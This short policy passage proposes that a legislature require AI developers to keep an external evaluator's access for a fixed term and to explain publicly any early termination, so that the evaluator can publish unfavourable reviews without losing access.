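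Publishing an evaluator's findings has the least effect when a finding is unwelcome enough for the developer to end the arrangement. To address this, a legislature could require developers to maintain an evaluator's access for a fixed term and to explain publicly why they ended it if they do so early. This wouldn't require creating a full supervisor first. The evaluator still couldn't stop a release, but it could publish an unfavourable review without losing the access it needs for the next one.
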